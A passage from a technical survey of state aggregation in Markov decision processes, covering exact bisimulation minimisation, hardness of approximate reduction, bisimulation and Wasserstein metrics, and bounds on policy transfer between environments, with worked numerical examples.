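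The result is the smallest exact model because the algorithm never separates two states that could have stayed together. In any homogeneous partition, members of a group earn equal rewards, so each of the algorithm's initial groups is a union of groups from that partition. Two states in the same homogeneous group also have equal probabilities of moving into each homogeneous group, and therefore into any union of them, so no split can separate them. Every split adds a group, so there are at most |S| − 1 splits.

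Dean and Givan adapted this method in 1997 from algorithms that minimise finite automata. They designed it to work on MDPs described by variables, without listing every state. For example, 20 yes-or-no variables define about a million states. But Givan and colleagues showed that even the exact problem is NP-hard for MDPs in this form. The polynomial running time applies to MDPs written out as tables.

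### Testing whether two MDPs are equivalent

Even-Dar and Mansour use the splitting algorithm to test whether two MDPs, M₁ and M₂, are exactly equivalent:

1. Minimise M₁ to D₁ and M₂ to D₂. If D₁ and D₂ have different numbers of states, the answer is no.
2. Place D₁ and D₂ side by side as a single MDP, with no transitions between them.
3. Minimise this MDP to D. The answer is yes if D has as many states as D₁, and no otherwise.

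For example, suppose one machine fails with probability 0.10 per step and another with probability 0.12, and both stay broken once they fail. Each has two states and is already minimal. Together they have four states. The splitting algorithm merges the two broken states but not the two working ones, so D has three states and the machines are not equivalent.

The test is correct because two states of D₁ can never share a group in D. If they did, restricting the groups of D to D₁ would give a smaller exact model of D₁, which is already minimal. The same holds for D₂, so each group of D contains at most one state from each side. If D has no more states than D₁, every group must be a pair, and the pairs match the states of D₁ one to one with states of D₂ that have the same rewards and transition probabilities.

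Conversely, suppose that M₁ and M₂ are equivalent. Then D₁ and D₂ are copies of each other, so each state in one has a twin in the other. Twins have equal rewards, so they start in the same group. As long as every pair of twins is together, twins have equal probabilities of moving into each group, so no split separates them. D therefore has as many states as D₁.

A test with a tolerance would be more useful, but it is much harder to compute. For Markov chains with labelled states, Spork and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether two chains can become equivalent when each next-state distribution may change by at most ε in L1. (An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a proposed solution is easy to check.)

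### Why a tolerance makes the problem hard

Even-Dar and Mansour prove NP-hardness by turning a clustering problem into an MDP. The problem is to decide whether n points, each with m coordinates, can form at most K clusters in which no two points are more than ε apart. Each point becomes a state and each coordinate an action, and the reward for action j in state i is the jth coordinate of point i. Every action in every state leads to each of the n states with probability 1/n.

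The probability of moving into a group is then the size of the group divided by n, whatever the current state. Every grouping therefore has zero transition error, so only rewards matter, and grouping states with similar rewards is the clustering problem. A fast algorithm for finding the smallest reduced model would also solve the clustering problem quickly.

The proof does not quite match the paper's Definition 3. The clustering problem limits the distance between any two points in a cluster, while the definition limits each state's distance to a representative, which allows two states in the same cluster to be 2ε apart. The proof also combines the reward differences for all actions into one distance, while the definition limits the difference for each action separately.

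Both mismatches can be fixed. For any one action, a group's rewards all lie within ε of some number exactly when the highest and lowest differ by at most 2ε, because the representative's reward can then be their midpoint. This midpoint can differ between actions, so Definition 3 corresponds to clustering in the L∞ distance with a pairwise limit of 2ε.

This version is also hard, by a reduction from graph colouring. It is NP-complete to decide whether the vertices of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The reduction makes each vertex a state and each edge an action. The action for an edge earns 0 at one end of the edge, 1 at the other end and 1/2 in every other state, and all transitions are uniform as before. With ε = 1/4, a group cannot contain both ends of an edge, because no representative reward is within 1/4 of both 0 and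 1. In any other group, the rewards for each action span at most 1/2, so their midpoint is within 1/4 of all of them. The graph therefore has a valid colouring with three colours exactly when the MDP has a 1/4-homogeneous partition with at most three groups.

All the difficulty in these MDPs comes from the rewards, but transitions alone can make the problem hard. In *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation*, Kiefer and Tang (2021) consider Markov chains, which have no actions, and use fixed state labels instead of rewards. They start from the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers p₁, …, p_n, with total T, add up to N. In their chain, state s moves to state s_i with probability p_i/T, and a fair coin toss then determines the move from each s_i. Another state, t, moves to t₁ with probability N/T and otherwise to t₂, and the moves from these two states depend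 on coins with opposite biases of 1/(2T). The tolerance, also 1/(2T), is just large enough to match each fair coin with one of the biased coins, but too small to match the biased coins with each other.

A reduction to five states has to merge s with t. The states s_i that merge with t₁ must then have a total probability of N/T, so their numbers add up to N. The tolerance is too small to allow an error of even 1 in this sum. Finding the smallest approximate model is therefore NP-hard even when the target has only five states.

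A small model also does not have to come from merging similar states. Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2018), in *On the Metric-based Approximate Minimization of Markov Chains*, look for the closest chain with at most k states, using a behavioural distance that ranges from 0 to 1. In one example, merging the two most similar states gives a five-state chain at a distance of at least 1/4 from the original, while a different five-state chain is only 1/6 away. This problem is also NP-hard, and the general-purpose solvers they tried could not handle chains with more than five states.

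### An algorithm that relaxes both size and tolerance

Since the smallest approximate model is hard to find, Even-Dar and Mansour give a polynomial-time algorithm that may return a model that is larger than necessary or has an error above ε. They call this a bicriteria approximation.

The algorithm builds a graph whose vertices are the states of the MDP, with an edge between two states if their rewards differ by at most ε for every action. It then repeatedly tests the edges. For an edge between s and t, it finds the connected components C₁, …, C_l of the current graph and deletes the edge if, for some action a,

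Σ_i | P(C_i|s,a) − P(C_i|t,a) | > ε.

Deleting an edge can break up a component, which can make other edges fail their tests, so the algorithm repeats the tests until a full pass deletes nothing. It then measures the diameter of each component, which is the largest number of edges on a shortest path between two of its states. If any diameter is at least √|S|, the algorithm returns the original MDP. Otherwise it merges each component into one state, using any member as the representative.

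Suppose a machine has three working states, with failure probabilities of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, and two broken states for different faults that are never repaired. The tolerance ε is 0.05. Edges connect states with equal rewards, so the working states are all connected to one another, and the two broken states to each other. The first and third working states differ by 0.04 on failing and 0.04 on continuing. This total of 0.08 exceeds ε, so the algorithm deletes the edge between them. It keeps the other two edges between working states, which have errors of 0.04. The working states are still connected through the middle one, forming a component with a diameter of 2. This is less than √5, so the algorithm returns a model with one working and one broken state. A model that kept every pair of merged states within ε would need at least three states, but the algorithm returns a smaller one by accepting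 an error of 0.08 between the first and third working states.

### Why the algorithm works

A grouping of states is legal if, for each action, any two states in the same group have rewards that differ by at most ε and distributions over the next group that differ by at most ε in L1 distance. The proof depends on the algorithm never deleting an edge between two states that share a group in some legal grouping.

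At the start, an edge joins every pair of states in a legal group, because their rewards are close enough. As long as these edges remain, every connected component is a union of legal groups. For any component, the difference between s and t in the probability of moving into it is then at most the sum of their differences for the groups inside it. The total of these differences over all components is therefore at most the total over all groups, which is at most ε when s and t share a group. So the edge between them passes every test.

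Suppose first that some component has a diameter of at least √|S|. Then it contains a shortest path with more than √|S| states. A legal group can contain at most two states from this path, because all members of a group are directly connected and three would allow a shortcut. Every legal grouping therefore has more than √|S|/2 groups. The algorithm returns all |S| states with no error, which is less than 2√|S| times the minimum size.

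If every diameter is below √|S|, the merged model is no larger than the minimum, and its error is below √|S|·ε. The size bound holds because each component is a union of legal groups, so there are no more components than groups in the smallest legal grouping. The error bound holds because every remaining edge passed the last round of tests, so neighbouring states differ by at most ε in rewards and transitions. By the triangle inequality, two states connected by a path of d edges then differ by at most dε.

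This proof again uses a pairwise tolerance, and here the mismatch with Definition 3 can break the result. Consider an MDP with uniform transitions and ten actions, each earning either 0 or 2ε, with one state for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of rewards. A representative that earns ε for every action is within ε of every state, so Definition 3 allows a model with one state. But any two states differ in reward by 2ε for at least one action, so the algorithm's graph has no edges and it returns 1,024 groups, far more than the guaranteed maximum of 2√1024 = 64 times the minimum. Running the algorithm with a tolerance of 2ε restores the guarantee, because states within ε of a common representative are within 2ε of each other. The size factor stays the same, and the error bound doubles to 2√|S|·ε.

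### What the guarantee is worth

For an MDP with 10,000 states, √|S| is 100. A single component with a diameter of 100 is enough to make the algorithm return the original model unreduced, which may be almost 200 times larger than necessary. If all diameters are smaller, the error can approach 100ε. With ε = 0.001, that is an error of 0.1 in rewards and in L1. For γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, Even-Dar and Mansour's Lemma 3 then bounds the value difference by

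0.1 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 10,

which equals V_max and so guarantees nothing. Lobel and Parr's exact bound is about 3.8 for the same errors, but at γ = 0.99 it is already 85 percent of V_max. To guarantee a value difference of at most 10 percent of V_max through Lemma 3 at γ = 0.9, ε would have to be 0.0001, and few states are likely to be that similar unless they are exact duplicates.

The threshold of √|S| balances the two kinds of failure. With a threshold of d, the same proof gives a size factor of 2|S|/d and an error of dε. Lowering d to 10 keeps the error below 10ε, but the model may then be up to 2,000 times larger than necessary.

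The algorithm can do much better than its guarantee. If the largest diameter turns out to be 3, the error is at most 0.003 and Lemma 3 bounds the value difference by 0.3. When the algorithm fails, a user can still run the exact splitting algorithm to remove duplicates without error.

Even-Dar and Mansour also suggest a stricter edge test, though they could not prove a better guarantee for it. In the basic test, probability that s and t send to the same component counts as matching, even if the next states are far apart within it. The stricter test matches next states only if an edge connects them, and deletes the edge between s and t if it can match less than 1 − ε/2 of the probability.

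### Recovering structure from noisy probabilities

Kiefer and Tang guarantee a small error but not a small model. Their best-performing algorithm resembles exact splitting, but it keeps two states together when their probabilities of moving into the current groups differ by at most a chosen tolerance in L1 distance. It then merges each group, averages the members' probabilities and repeats the process on the smaller chain. The errors add up over these rounds, so the total after two rounds is at most twice the tolerance, regardless of the number of states.

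They tested it on models of communication protocols and randomised algorithms, after adding errors of about 0.0001 to the transition probabilities:

| Model | Original states | Exact minimum without noise | Exact minimum with noise | Approximate, tolerance 0.001 | Approximate, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-stabilising network | 32 | 4 | 23 | 4 | 4 |
| Retransmission protocol | 1,349 | 647 | 961 | 647 | 196 |

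With a tolerance of 0.001, the algorithm reduces both models to the size of their noise-free minimum in one round. With 0.1, it also merges states of the retransmission protocol that would behave differently even without noise. A user therefore needs a rough idea of how large the noise is. The result can also depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the states. Kiefer and Tang worked only with Markov chains and left the extension to MDPs open.

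Another approach merges only states whose equivalence does not depend on the exact probabilities. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, require two states to remain equivalent under every change to the probabilities of existing transitions. They prove that states that remain equivalent under all sufficiently small changes also remain equivalent under large ones, and find all such states in polynomial time.

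Two different states are equivalent in this sense only if they have the same label and every possible successor of one is equivalent to every possible successor of the other, so both must be certain to move to the same group of equivalent states. W1 and W2 in the splitting example do not qualify, because each can lead to either a working or a failed state. The method is useful for models with many steps whose outcome is certain, but it cannot merge states that only have similar risks. Deciding instead whether some choice of probabilities would make two states equivalent is NP-complete.

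### Grouping states by value

A planner who only needs accurate values can group states with similar optimal values, even if their transitions differ. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that the error in the computed values is then at most ε/(1−γ), where ε is the largest difference in optimal value within a group. The bound requires a condition on how states and groups correspond, and a two-state counterexample shows that it can fail otherwise. The horizon factor, 1/(1−γ), appears only once because ε already measures a difference in long-run value. However, the optimal values are usually what the planner is trying to find. Grouping states by a bisimulation metric avoids this problem, and *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives a new error bound for this approach (see "Comparing environments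 whose states or actions do not match").

An agent can also learn while treating each group as a single state. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds how much value the agent can lose this way in one episode, and the bound is tight up to a constant factor. If the agent explores optimistically, favouring actions that might still turn out to be good, the grouping error hinders its learning, but the agent does not need to know in advance how large the error is.

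Using more groups should reduce the error, but the number needed can grow quickly. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the range of rewards for each action into intervals of width ε and groups states whose rewards fall in the same intervals. This takes up to (1/ε)^|A| groups, so four actions and a reward error of 0.1 can require 10,000 groups. The paper's bound on the transition error with G groups is proportional to G^(−1/(G|A|)), which approaches 1 as G grows, so the bound does not show that adding groups makes the transition error small.

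### Dividing a continuous space into cells

If states have positions, such as a temperature or the angles of a robot arm, nearby states usually behave alike. A modeller can then divide the space into cells and treat each cell as one state, without searching for the best grouping. Biçer, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning*, bound the resulting error in the optimal value. They assume that when the state moves by a distance d, the cost of a step changes by at most α_c·d and the next-state distribution by at most α_T·d in total variation. If no step costs more than c_max, the error is at most

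(α_c + γ α_T c_max/(1−γ)) × the expected discounted sum of L(x_t),

for the policy that makes the sum largest. L(x) is the average distance from x to the points in its cell. The two terms in the first bracket correspond to the reward and transition errors of the simulation lemma, with distances in place of ε_R and ε_T.

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, α_c, α_T and c_max are all 1, and γ is 0.9. The first bracket is then 10. With cells of width w, the discounted sum is at most 10w, so the error is at most 100w. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percent of V_max requires w = 0.01, or 100 cells. If the state has three coordinates and distances are summed over them, each side of a cell must be a third as long, so the same guarantee requires 300³, or 27 million, cells.

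In an unbounded space, a finite number of cells cannot all be small. Biçer and colleagues handle this by assuming that the process tends to return from distant states. More precisely, the expected m-th power of the state's distance from the origin has to shrink by a fixed proportion at each step, apart from a constant. With n coordinates and M cells, the error then falls at least as fast as

M^(−(1 − 1/m)/n),

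up to a constant factor. For m = 2, halving this bound takes four times as many cells with one coordinate and 64 times as many with three. A modeller can reduce the error by using smaller cells where the process spends most of its time, since the bound weights each cell by how often a policy visits it.

Similar results hold for long-run average costs if every action in every state has at least a fixed chance of restarting the process from a common distribution. That chance replaces 1−γ in the bound. When an agent learns the model from data, its exploration determines how much weight each point in a cell receives. This gives the modeller less control over the approximation, but the error still goes to zero as the cells become finer. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) extends the approach to agents that cannot observe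 the state directly, and gives an explicit rate at which policies from the finite model approach the optimum.

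## Comparing environments whose states or actions do not match

Suppose a robot arm's current position and command fully determine its next position, and a simulator predicts that position with an error of one millimetre. The true next-state distribution puts all its probability on one point, and the simulator's puts it all on another, so the L1 distance between them is 2, the largest possible. It would also be 2 if the error were a metre. A simulation lemma based on L1 distance therefore guarantees nothing about this simulator, however small its error is.

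The L1 distance treats any two different states as having nothing in common. It also requires the two environments to have the same states, either from the start or after grouping. Researchers have removed both limitations by measuring how far apart states are, first by position and then by behaviour.

### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance, also called the Kantorovich distance, is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between states. Let λ(u,v) be the amount moved from state u to state v, and let d(u,v) be the distance between them. For distributions P and Q,

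W(P,Q) = min Σ λ(u,v) d(u,v).

The minimum is over all plans that take exactly P(u) from each state u and deliver exactly Q(v) to each state v.

In one example, an action leads to states A, B, C and D with true probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while the model gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. If the states lie on a line in that order, one metre apart, one optimal plan for turning the true distribution into the model's moves probability 0.1 from A to C and 0.1 from B to D. Each move covers two metres, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 metres. If the order is A, C, B, D, each move covers one metre and the distance falls to 0.2 metres. The total variation is 0.2 in both cases because it does not depend on the order. It equals the Wasserstein distance when any two different states are exactly 1 apart.

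For the robot arm, all the probability moves by one millimetre, so the Wasserstein distance is one millimetre. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) gives an example with random transitions. The environment adds c₁ to the state or subtracts it, with equal probability, and the model does the same with c₂. Unless c₁ and c₂ are equal, the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions from a given state is 1, while the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|.

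### When a small displacement has a small effect

A difference of a millimetre in position matters little only if nearby positions lead to similar rewards and similar futures. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if changing its input by a distance x changes its output by at most Kx. Asadi and colleagues assume that rewards are Lipschitz with constant K_R and that transitions are Lipschitz in both environments. K̄ is the smaller of the two transition constants, and Δ is the largest Wasserstein distance between a true next-state distribution and the model's.

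After one step, the two environments are at most Δ apart. The next step stretches this gap by a factor of at most K̄ and adds a new error of at most Δ. After n steps the gap is therefore at most

Δ(1 + K̄ + K̄² + … + K̄^(n−1)).

Multiplying by K_R gives the largest difference in expected reward at that step. Discounting and summing over all steps gives

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γK_RΔ / ((1−γ)(1−γK̄)),

provided that γK̄ is below 1. The bound that Neufeld and Sester proved for robust planning has a denominator of the same form.

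Suppose the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the model is off by one millimetre and γ is 0.99. If K̄ is 0.9, so that gaps shrink by a tenth at each step, the value changes by at most about 0.9. If gaps neither grow nor shrink, the bound is 9.9 and again contains two factors of the effective horizon. If gaps grow by two percent per step, γK̄ exceeds 1 and there is no bound. The formula is exact for an environment that multiplies the state by K, a model that also adds Δ, and a reward proportional to the state, so no smaller bound holds in general under these assumptions.

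These assumptions exclude some ordinary environments. A robot that stops a millimetre before a ledge has a different future from one that stops a millimetre beyond it, and no finite constant bounds that jump. Obstacles can raise the constant even on a grid. If a wall blocks an agent in one square while an agent in the next square moves away, the distance between them grows from 1 to 2. Asadi and colleagues assign such a grid a constant of 2, and if both environments have that constant, the value bound requires a discount factor below 0.5.

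The value bound also assumes that the agent takes the same action in every state, so it does not cover policies whose actions depend on the state. A controller that switches abruptly between commands can turn a small difference in position into a large difference in movement. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers policies that draw actions from a normal distribution in an environment with deterministic transitions. Its bound has the same form, multiplied by a factor that grows with how quickly the mean and spread of the actions change with the state.

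Asadi and colleagues tested when the Wasserstein distance predicts the error in values by generating 100,000 random ten-state processes, each with a random model. When each state's reward was its number in the list, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, the Wasserstein error correlated strongly with the error in predicted value. When the rewards were random, it had no advantage over total variation. In another experiment, they trained policies in learned models of two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, and tested them in the original tasks. They limited the size of the weights in the models' neural networks, which limits the networks' Lipschitz constants. An intermediate limit gave the best policies. Presumably, a very strict limit keeps the network from fitting the real dynamics, while a loose one lets its errors grow over many steps.

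### Measuring distance by behaviour

In the experiment with random rewards, a state's position carried no information about its value. Ferns and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the distance between states from rewards and transitions. Two states are close if they earn similar rewards and move to states that are themselves close. With rewards in their original units, the bisimulation metric satisfies

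d(s,t) = max_a { |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γ W_d(P(·|s,a), P(·|t,a)) }.

W_d is the Wasserstein distance with d as the distance between states. Since d appears on both sides, the equation defines it as a fixed point, as the Bellman equation does for values. One can compute d by setting all distances to 0 and repeatedly substituting the current distances into the right-hand side. The original paper also weights the reward and transition terms. The usual weights, 1−γ and γ, only rescale the metric so that it lies between 0 and 1.

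Suppose a new machine fails with probability 0.10 per step and an old one with probability 0.12. Each earns a reward of 1 per step while it works and nothing after it fails, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first round treats all next states as identical, so only rewards matter. New and Old are therefore at distance 0, and each is at distance 1 from Failed.

In the second round, 0.88 of the probability moves from New to Old at no cost, 0.10 stays on Failed, and the remaining 0.02 moves from New to Failed at a cost of 1. The distance between New and Old is therefore 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. For New and Failed, all of New's probability has to end up on Failed. Moving the 0.9 that is on New has a cost of 0.9, so the distance is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81.

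| Round | New and Old | New and Failed | Old and Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 1.81 | 1.792 |
| Limit | 0.455 | 5.263 | 4.808 |

The new machine has value 5.263 and the old one 4.808, so in this example the metric equals the difference in value. Unlike exact equivalence, the metric also changes smoothly with the failure probabilities. It approaches 0 as the two probabilities approach each other, and equals 0 only when the states are exactly equivalent.

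In general the metric is an upper bound on the difference in optimal value. The proof runs value iteration alongside the computation of the metric, both starting from 0. Suppose that after n rounds |V_n(u) − V_n(v)| ≤ d_n(u,v) for every pair of states. A difference between two maxima is at most the largest difference for any one action, so

|V_{n+1}(s) − V_{n+1}(t)| ≤ max_a { |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γ |Σ_u P(u|s,a)V_n(u) − Σ_v P(v|t,a)V_n(v)| }.

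For any plan λ that turns the first distribution into the second, the difference between the two averages equals Σ λ(u,v)[V_n(u) − V_n(v)]. By assumption, its size is at most Σ λ(u,v)d_n(u,v), the cost of the plan. Choosing the cheapest plan bounds the right-hand side by d_{n+1}(s,t). The inequality therefore holds after every round and in the limit:

|V⋆(s) − V⋆(t)| ≤ d(s,t).

The metric can be much larger than this difference because it depends on every action, including those no sensible agent would take. Suppose that states X and Y both offer an action "work", which earns 1, and an action "idle", which earns 0 in X and 0.9 in Y. Both actions leave the state unchanged. At γ = 0.9, each state has an optimal value of 10, but the distance satisfies d = 0.9 + 0.9d, so it is 9.

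Ferns and colleagues also tried a version of the metric that, when comparing next-state distributions, assigns a distance of 1 to any two states that are not exactly equivalent. On a grid of 25 squares, it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute than the full metric. But at γ = 0.9 it was of little use for merging states. As the tolerance rose, the states went abruptly from all being separate to all being in one group, whereas the full metric merged them gradually.

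### Matching differently named actions

The bisimulation metric matches actions by name, comparing "north" only with "north", so it misses symmetries. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, 2008) describes a cross with a reward at the centre and four arms of six squares each. Going south from the end of the northern arm is equivalent to going north from the end of the southern arm, since both lead towards the reward. Yet no two of the 25 squares are equivalent when actions have to match by name.

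Ravindran and Barto's MDP homomorphisms allow such matches. A homomorphism from one MDP to another consists of a mapping f between states and, for each state s, a mapping g_s between actions. It requires that

R(s,a) = R′(f(s), g_s(a)), and

P(s moves to a state that f maps to x | a) = P′(x | f(s), g_s(a)) for every state x of the second MDP.

The action mapping can differ from state to state. In the cross, "towards the centre" is south in one arm and north in another, so a model with seven states, the centre and six distances from it, can represent all 25 squares. A policy for this model also works in the original cross once each action is translated back into the correct direction for that arm.

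Exact homomorphisms are as fragile as exact equivalence, so Taylor and colleagues turned them into a metric. They first measure the distance between two state-action pairs:

δ((s,a),(t,b)) = |r(s,a) − r(t,b)| + γ W_d(P(·|s,a), P(·|t,b)).

Taylor and colleagues then match each action in s with the closest action in t, and each action in t with the closest action in s. The distance between the states is the largest distance between any matched pair. This is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of actions, and they call the resulting metric "lax". It is never larger than the bisimulation metric, and it still bounds the difference in optimal value. If the best action in s has a close match in t, an agent in t can do nearly as well as one in s.

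On the 25-square cross, where actions succeed with probability 0.8, grouping by the lax metric quickly reduced the squares to about six or seven groups. The older metric mostly merged neighbouring squares, which can behave quite differently. Because the guarantee for grouping states is twice as loose under the lax metric, Taylor and colleagues halved that metric's tolerance to make the comparison fair. The lax metric still gave much smaller models. They also showed that Ravindran and Barto's bound on approximate homomorphisms follows from their own bound if total variation replaces the Wasserstein distance.

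The lax metric is still pessimistic because two states are close only if every action, even a useless one, has a close match in the other state. Idling in X has no close match in Y, so the distance between the two states remains 9.

### Using distances to choose what to transfer

A metric defined on the states of one MDP can compare two MDPs if we treat them as separate parts of a single larger one. In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, Castro and Precup (2010) use distances between the states of a small task and a large one to decide which actions to carry over. They found the bisimulation metric too pessimistic, and less pessimistic variants led to better choices. Transferring actions that last several steps also worked better than transferring only single-step actions.

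Song, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes*, combine the distances between the states of two MDPs into a single distance between the MDPs. The MDPs must describe states in the same way, have matching actions and give equal rewards for reaching the same goals. The combined distance is either a Hausdorff distance between the two sets of states or a Wasserstein distance that gives every state in an MDP the same weight.

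The two versions can disagree. In one example, the first maze has four open squares and the second has an obstacle in one of them. The start squares are 10 apart, two of the intermediate squares are 5 apart and the goals are identical. The fourth square of the first maze is 20 away from everything in the second. The Hausdorff distance is 20, because a single unmatched square determines it. The Wasserstein distance is

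(10 + 5 + 0 + 20)/4 = 8.75.

Song and colleagues then transferred values between random mazes of 100 squares as a starting point for further learning. Transfer helped less as the Wasserstein distance between the mazes increased. Mazes less than 5 apart had similar obstacle layouts, while mazes about 25 apart had very different ones. The Hausdorff distance did not show this relation, although transfer from the closest mazes by either measure did speed up learning. Value iteration took 20 rounds without transfer, and between 11 and 15 when it started with values from the second, third or fourth closest maze. *A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning* (2024), which proposes another distance, cites this and other numerical evidence that transfer works better between similar MDPs.

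These experiments measure how much a good starting point speeds up learning. Someone who deploys a policy without further training needs a bound on its loss, and an average over states cannot provide one. A state that is very different in the new environment has a weight of only 1/|S| in the average, but the agent may spend all its time there.

### A metric between two MDPs

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, supply such a limit. For a state s of M₁ and a state s′ of M₂, they define

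d(s,s′) = max_a { |R₁(s,a) − R₂(s′,a)| + γ W_d(P₁(·|s,a), P₂(·|s′,a)) }.

The formula is the same as for one MDP, except that every comparison takes one state from each MDP. The two MDPs can have different numbers of states. If we put the new machine and the old one in separate MDPs, the distance between their working states is again 0.455. The proof that the metric bounds differences in optimal value also works for two MDPs.

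Earlier work had used similar formulas without establishing whether the result behaves like a distance. Tao and colleagues prove three properties. The first is symmetry, so it does not matter which MDP comes first. The second is a triangle inequality through any third MDP:

d(s,s′) ≤ d(s,s″) + d(s″,s′).

The distance between the first and last models in a chain, such as one from a full simulator to a simplified version and then to the real environment, is therefore at most the sum of the distances between consecutive models. This bound does not hold for the tolerances in ε-equivalence.

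The third property applies when both MDPs have the same states. Let R̄ be the largest reward difference between any state of one MDP and any state of the other under the same action, and let TV be the total variation between the two next-state distributions for a given state and action. Then the distance between a state in M₁ and the same state in M₂ is at most

(1/(1−γ)) × max { |R₁(s,a) − R₂(s,a)| + γR̄ TV/(1−γ) }.

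To derive this, consider a plan that leaves the shared probability where it is and moves only the rest. The amount moved is TV, and no move costs more than R̄/(1−γ). The shared part, 1 − TV, costs at most D, the largest distance between any state and its own counterpart. Tao and colleagues round 1 − TV up to 1 and solve for D. If we keep it, write δ for the largest TV and take R̄ to be 1, the result is

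D ≤ (ε_R + γδ/(1−γ)) / (1 − γ(1−δ)),

which is Lobel and Parr's exact worst-case bound in another form. The metric itself therefore loses nothing in this case, and the extra looseness comes only from the rounding.

### The transfer bound

Suppose that a policy π comes from a source MDP M₁ and that an agent will use it in a target MDP M₂. A mapping f assigns each target state to a source state, and in the target state s′ the agent acts as π does in f(s′). Let L₁ be the largest loss of π in the source compared with the best source policy, and L₂ its largest loss in the target. Let D now be the largest distance between a target state and its assigned source state. Tao and colleagues prove that

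L₂ ≤ 2D/(1−γ) + L₁(1+γ)/(1−γ).

The proof splits the loss into three parts. Writing s for f(s′),

V₂⋆(s′) − V₂^π(s′) = [V₂⋆(s′) − V₁⋆(s)] + [V₁⋆(s) − V₁^π(s)] + [V₁^π(s) − V₂^π(s′)].

The first bracket is at most D because the metric bounds differences in optimal value. The second is at most L₁. In the third, the policy chooses the same actions on both sides. If the values of the next states were optimal, the difference would be at most D. Replacing them with the policy's own values adds at most γL₁ in the source and γL₂ in the target. Altogether

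L₂ ≤ 2D + (1+γ)L₁ + γL₂,

and solving for L₂ gives the bound.

The factor on the source loss allows a policy that loses 0.1 in the source to lose as much as 1.9 in the target at γ = 0.9, even when D is 0. Losses can multiply like this because the agent may repeat in the target a mistake it makes only once in the source. Suppose the source has two equivalent states, s₁ and s₂, that both lead to s₂. In each, one action earns 1 and another earns 0.9. The policy takes the worse action in s₁ and the better one in s₂, so it loses 0.1 once. Suppose also that the target has a single state that always returns to itself, and that f assigns it to s₁. The distance is 0, but the agent repeats the mistake at every step and loses 0.1/(1−γ), or 1 at γ = 0.9. Choosing s₂ instead would have avoided the loss, but both states are at distance 0 from the target state, so the metric can't be used to choose between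 them.

An extended version of the work, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, allows the two environments to have different actions. It uses the same Hausdorff comparison as the lax metric and adds a mapping from source actions to target actions. If each action maps to its closest match in the current state, the transfer bound keeps the same form. With a poorer mapping, the bound also includes the resulting mismatch.

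### How tight the bound is

Tao and colleagues describe their bounds as strictly tighter than those from the standard bisimulation metric. This is true for grouping states, where each state takes on the rewards and transitions of a representative at most σ away in the bisimulation metric. Their bound on the error in optimal value is then σ/(1−γ), half the earlier 2σ/(1−γ). Their bound on the error in the distances between states is tighter by a factor of 2+γ, which is nearly three when γ is close to 1.

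They tested the bounds on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action can lead to half of the states. They ran 100 trials for each discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9, in steps of 0.1. Their bounds for grouping and for estimated probabilities were much closer to the actual errors than the older bounds were. For policy transfer, they compared the actual loss with their bound and with the measure of Song and colleagues. The new bound always held, as a proven bound must, so we learn more from the older measure's failure to bound the loss. Song and colleagues had designed that measure for choosing source tasks.

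The transfer bound is much less impressive when the two environments have the same states. Substituting the third property into it gives a transition term of

2γR̄ TV/(1−γ)³.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the three-step argument with the standard simulation lemma bounds the same loss by 2γ TV/(1−γ)². The table compares the two bounds for a total variation of 0.0001, exact rewards, R̄ = 1 and a policy that is optimal in the source.

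| γ | V_max | Bound through the metric | Direct bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 1.98 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 199,800 | 199.8 |

The additional horizon factor arises because D already measures a difference in long-run value, and the proof allows an error of D at every step. Tao and colleagues also define an on-policy metric that can be used to avoid this factor. It averages over one policy's actions and directly bounds the difference between that policy's values in the two MDPs, so using it for the third bracket makes the recursion unnecessary. The bound is then 2/(1−γ) times the one-step error plus L₁, which has two horizon factors for transitions and does not multiply the source loss.

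When the states differ, the direct L1 argument does not apply, but the metric still gives a guarantee. Distances can be as large as 1/(1−γ), yet the term 2D/(1−γ) is below V_max only if D is less than 0.5. For the guarantee to be useful, every target state therefore needs a source state less than 0.5 away. The new and old machines just meet this condition at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 their distance is 1.41. If X and Y are the only states of two separate MDPs, the best policy transfers without loss, but at γ = 0.9 the bound allows a loss of 180, although the largest possible loss is 10.

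### What it takes to compute the distance

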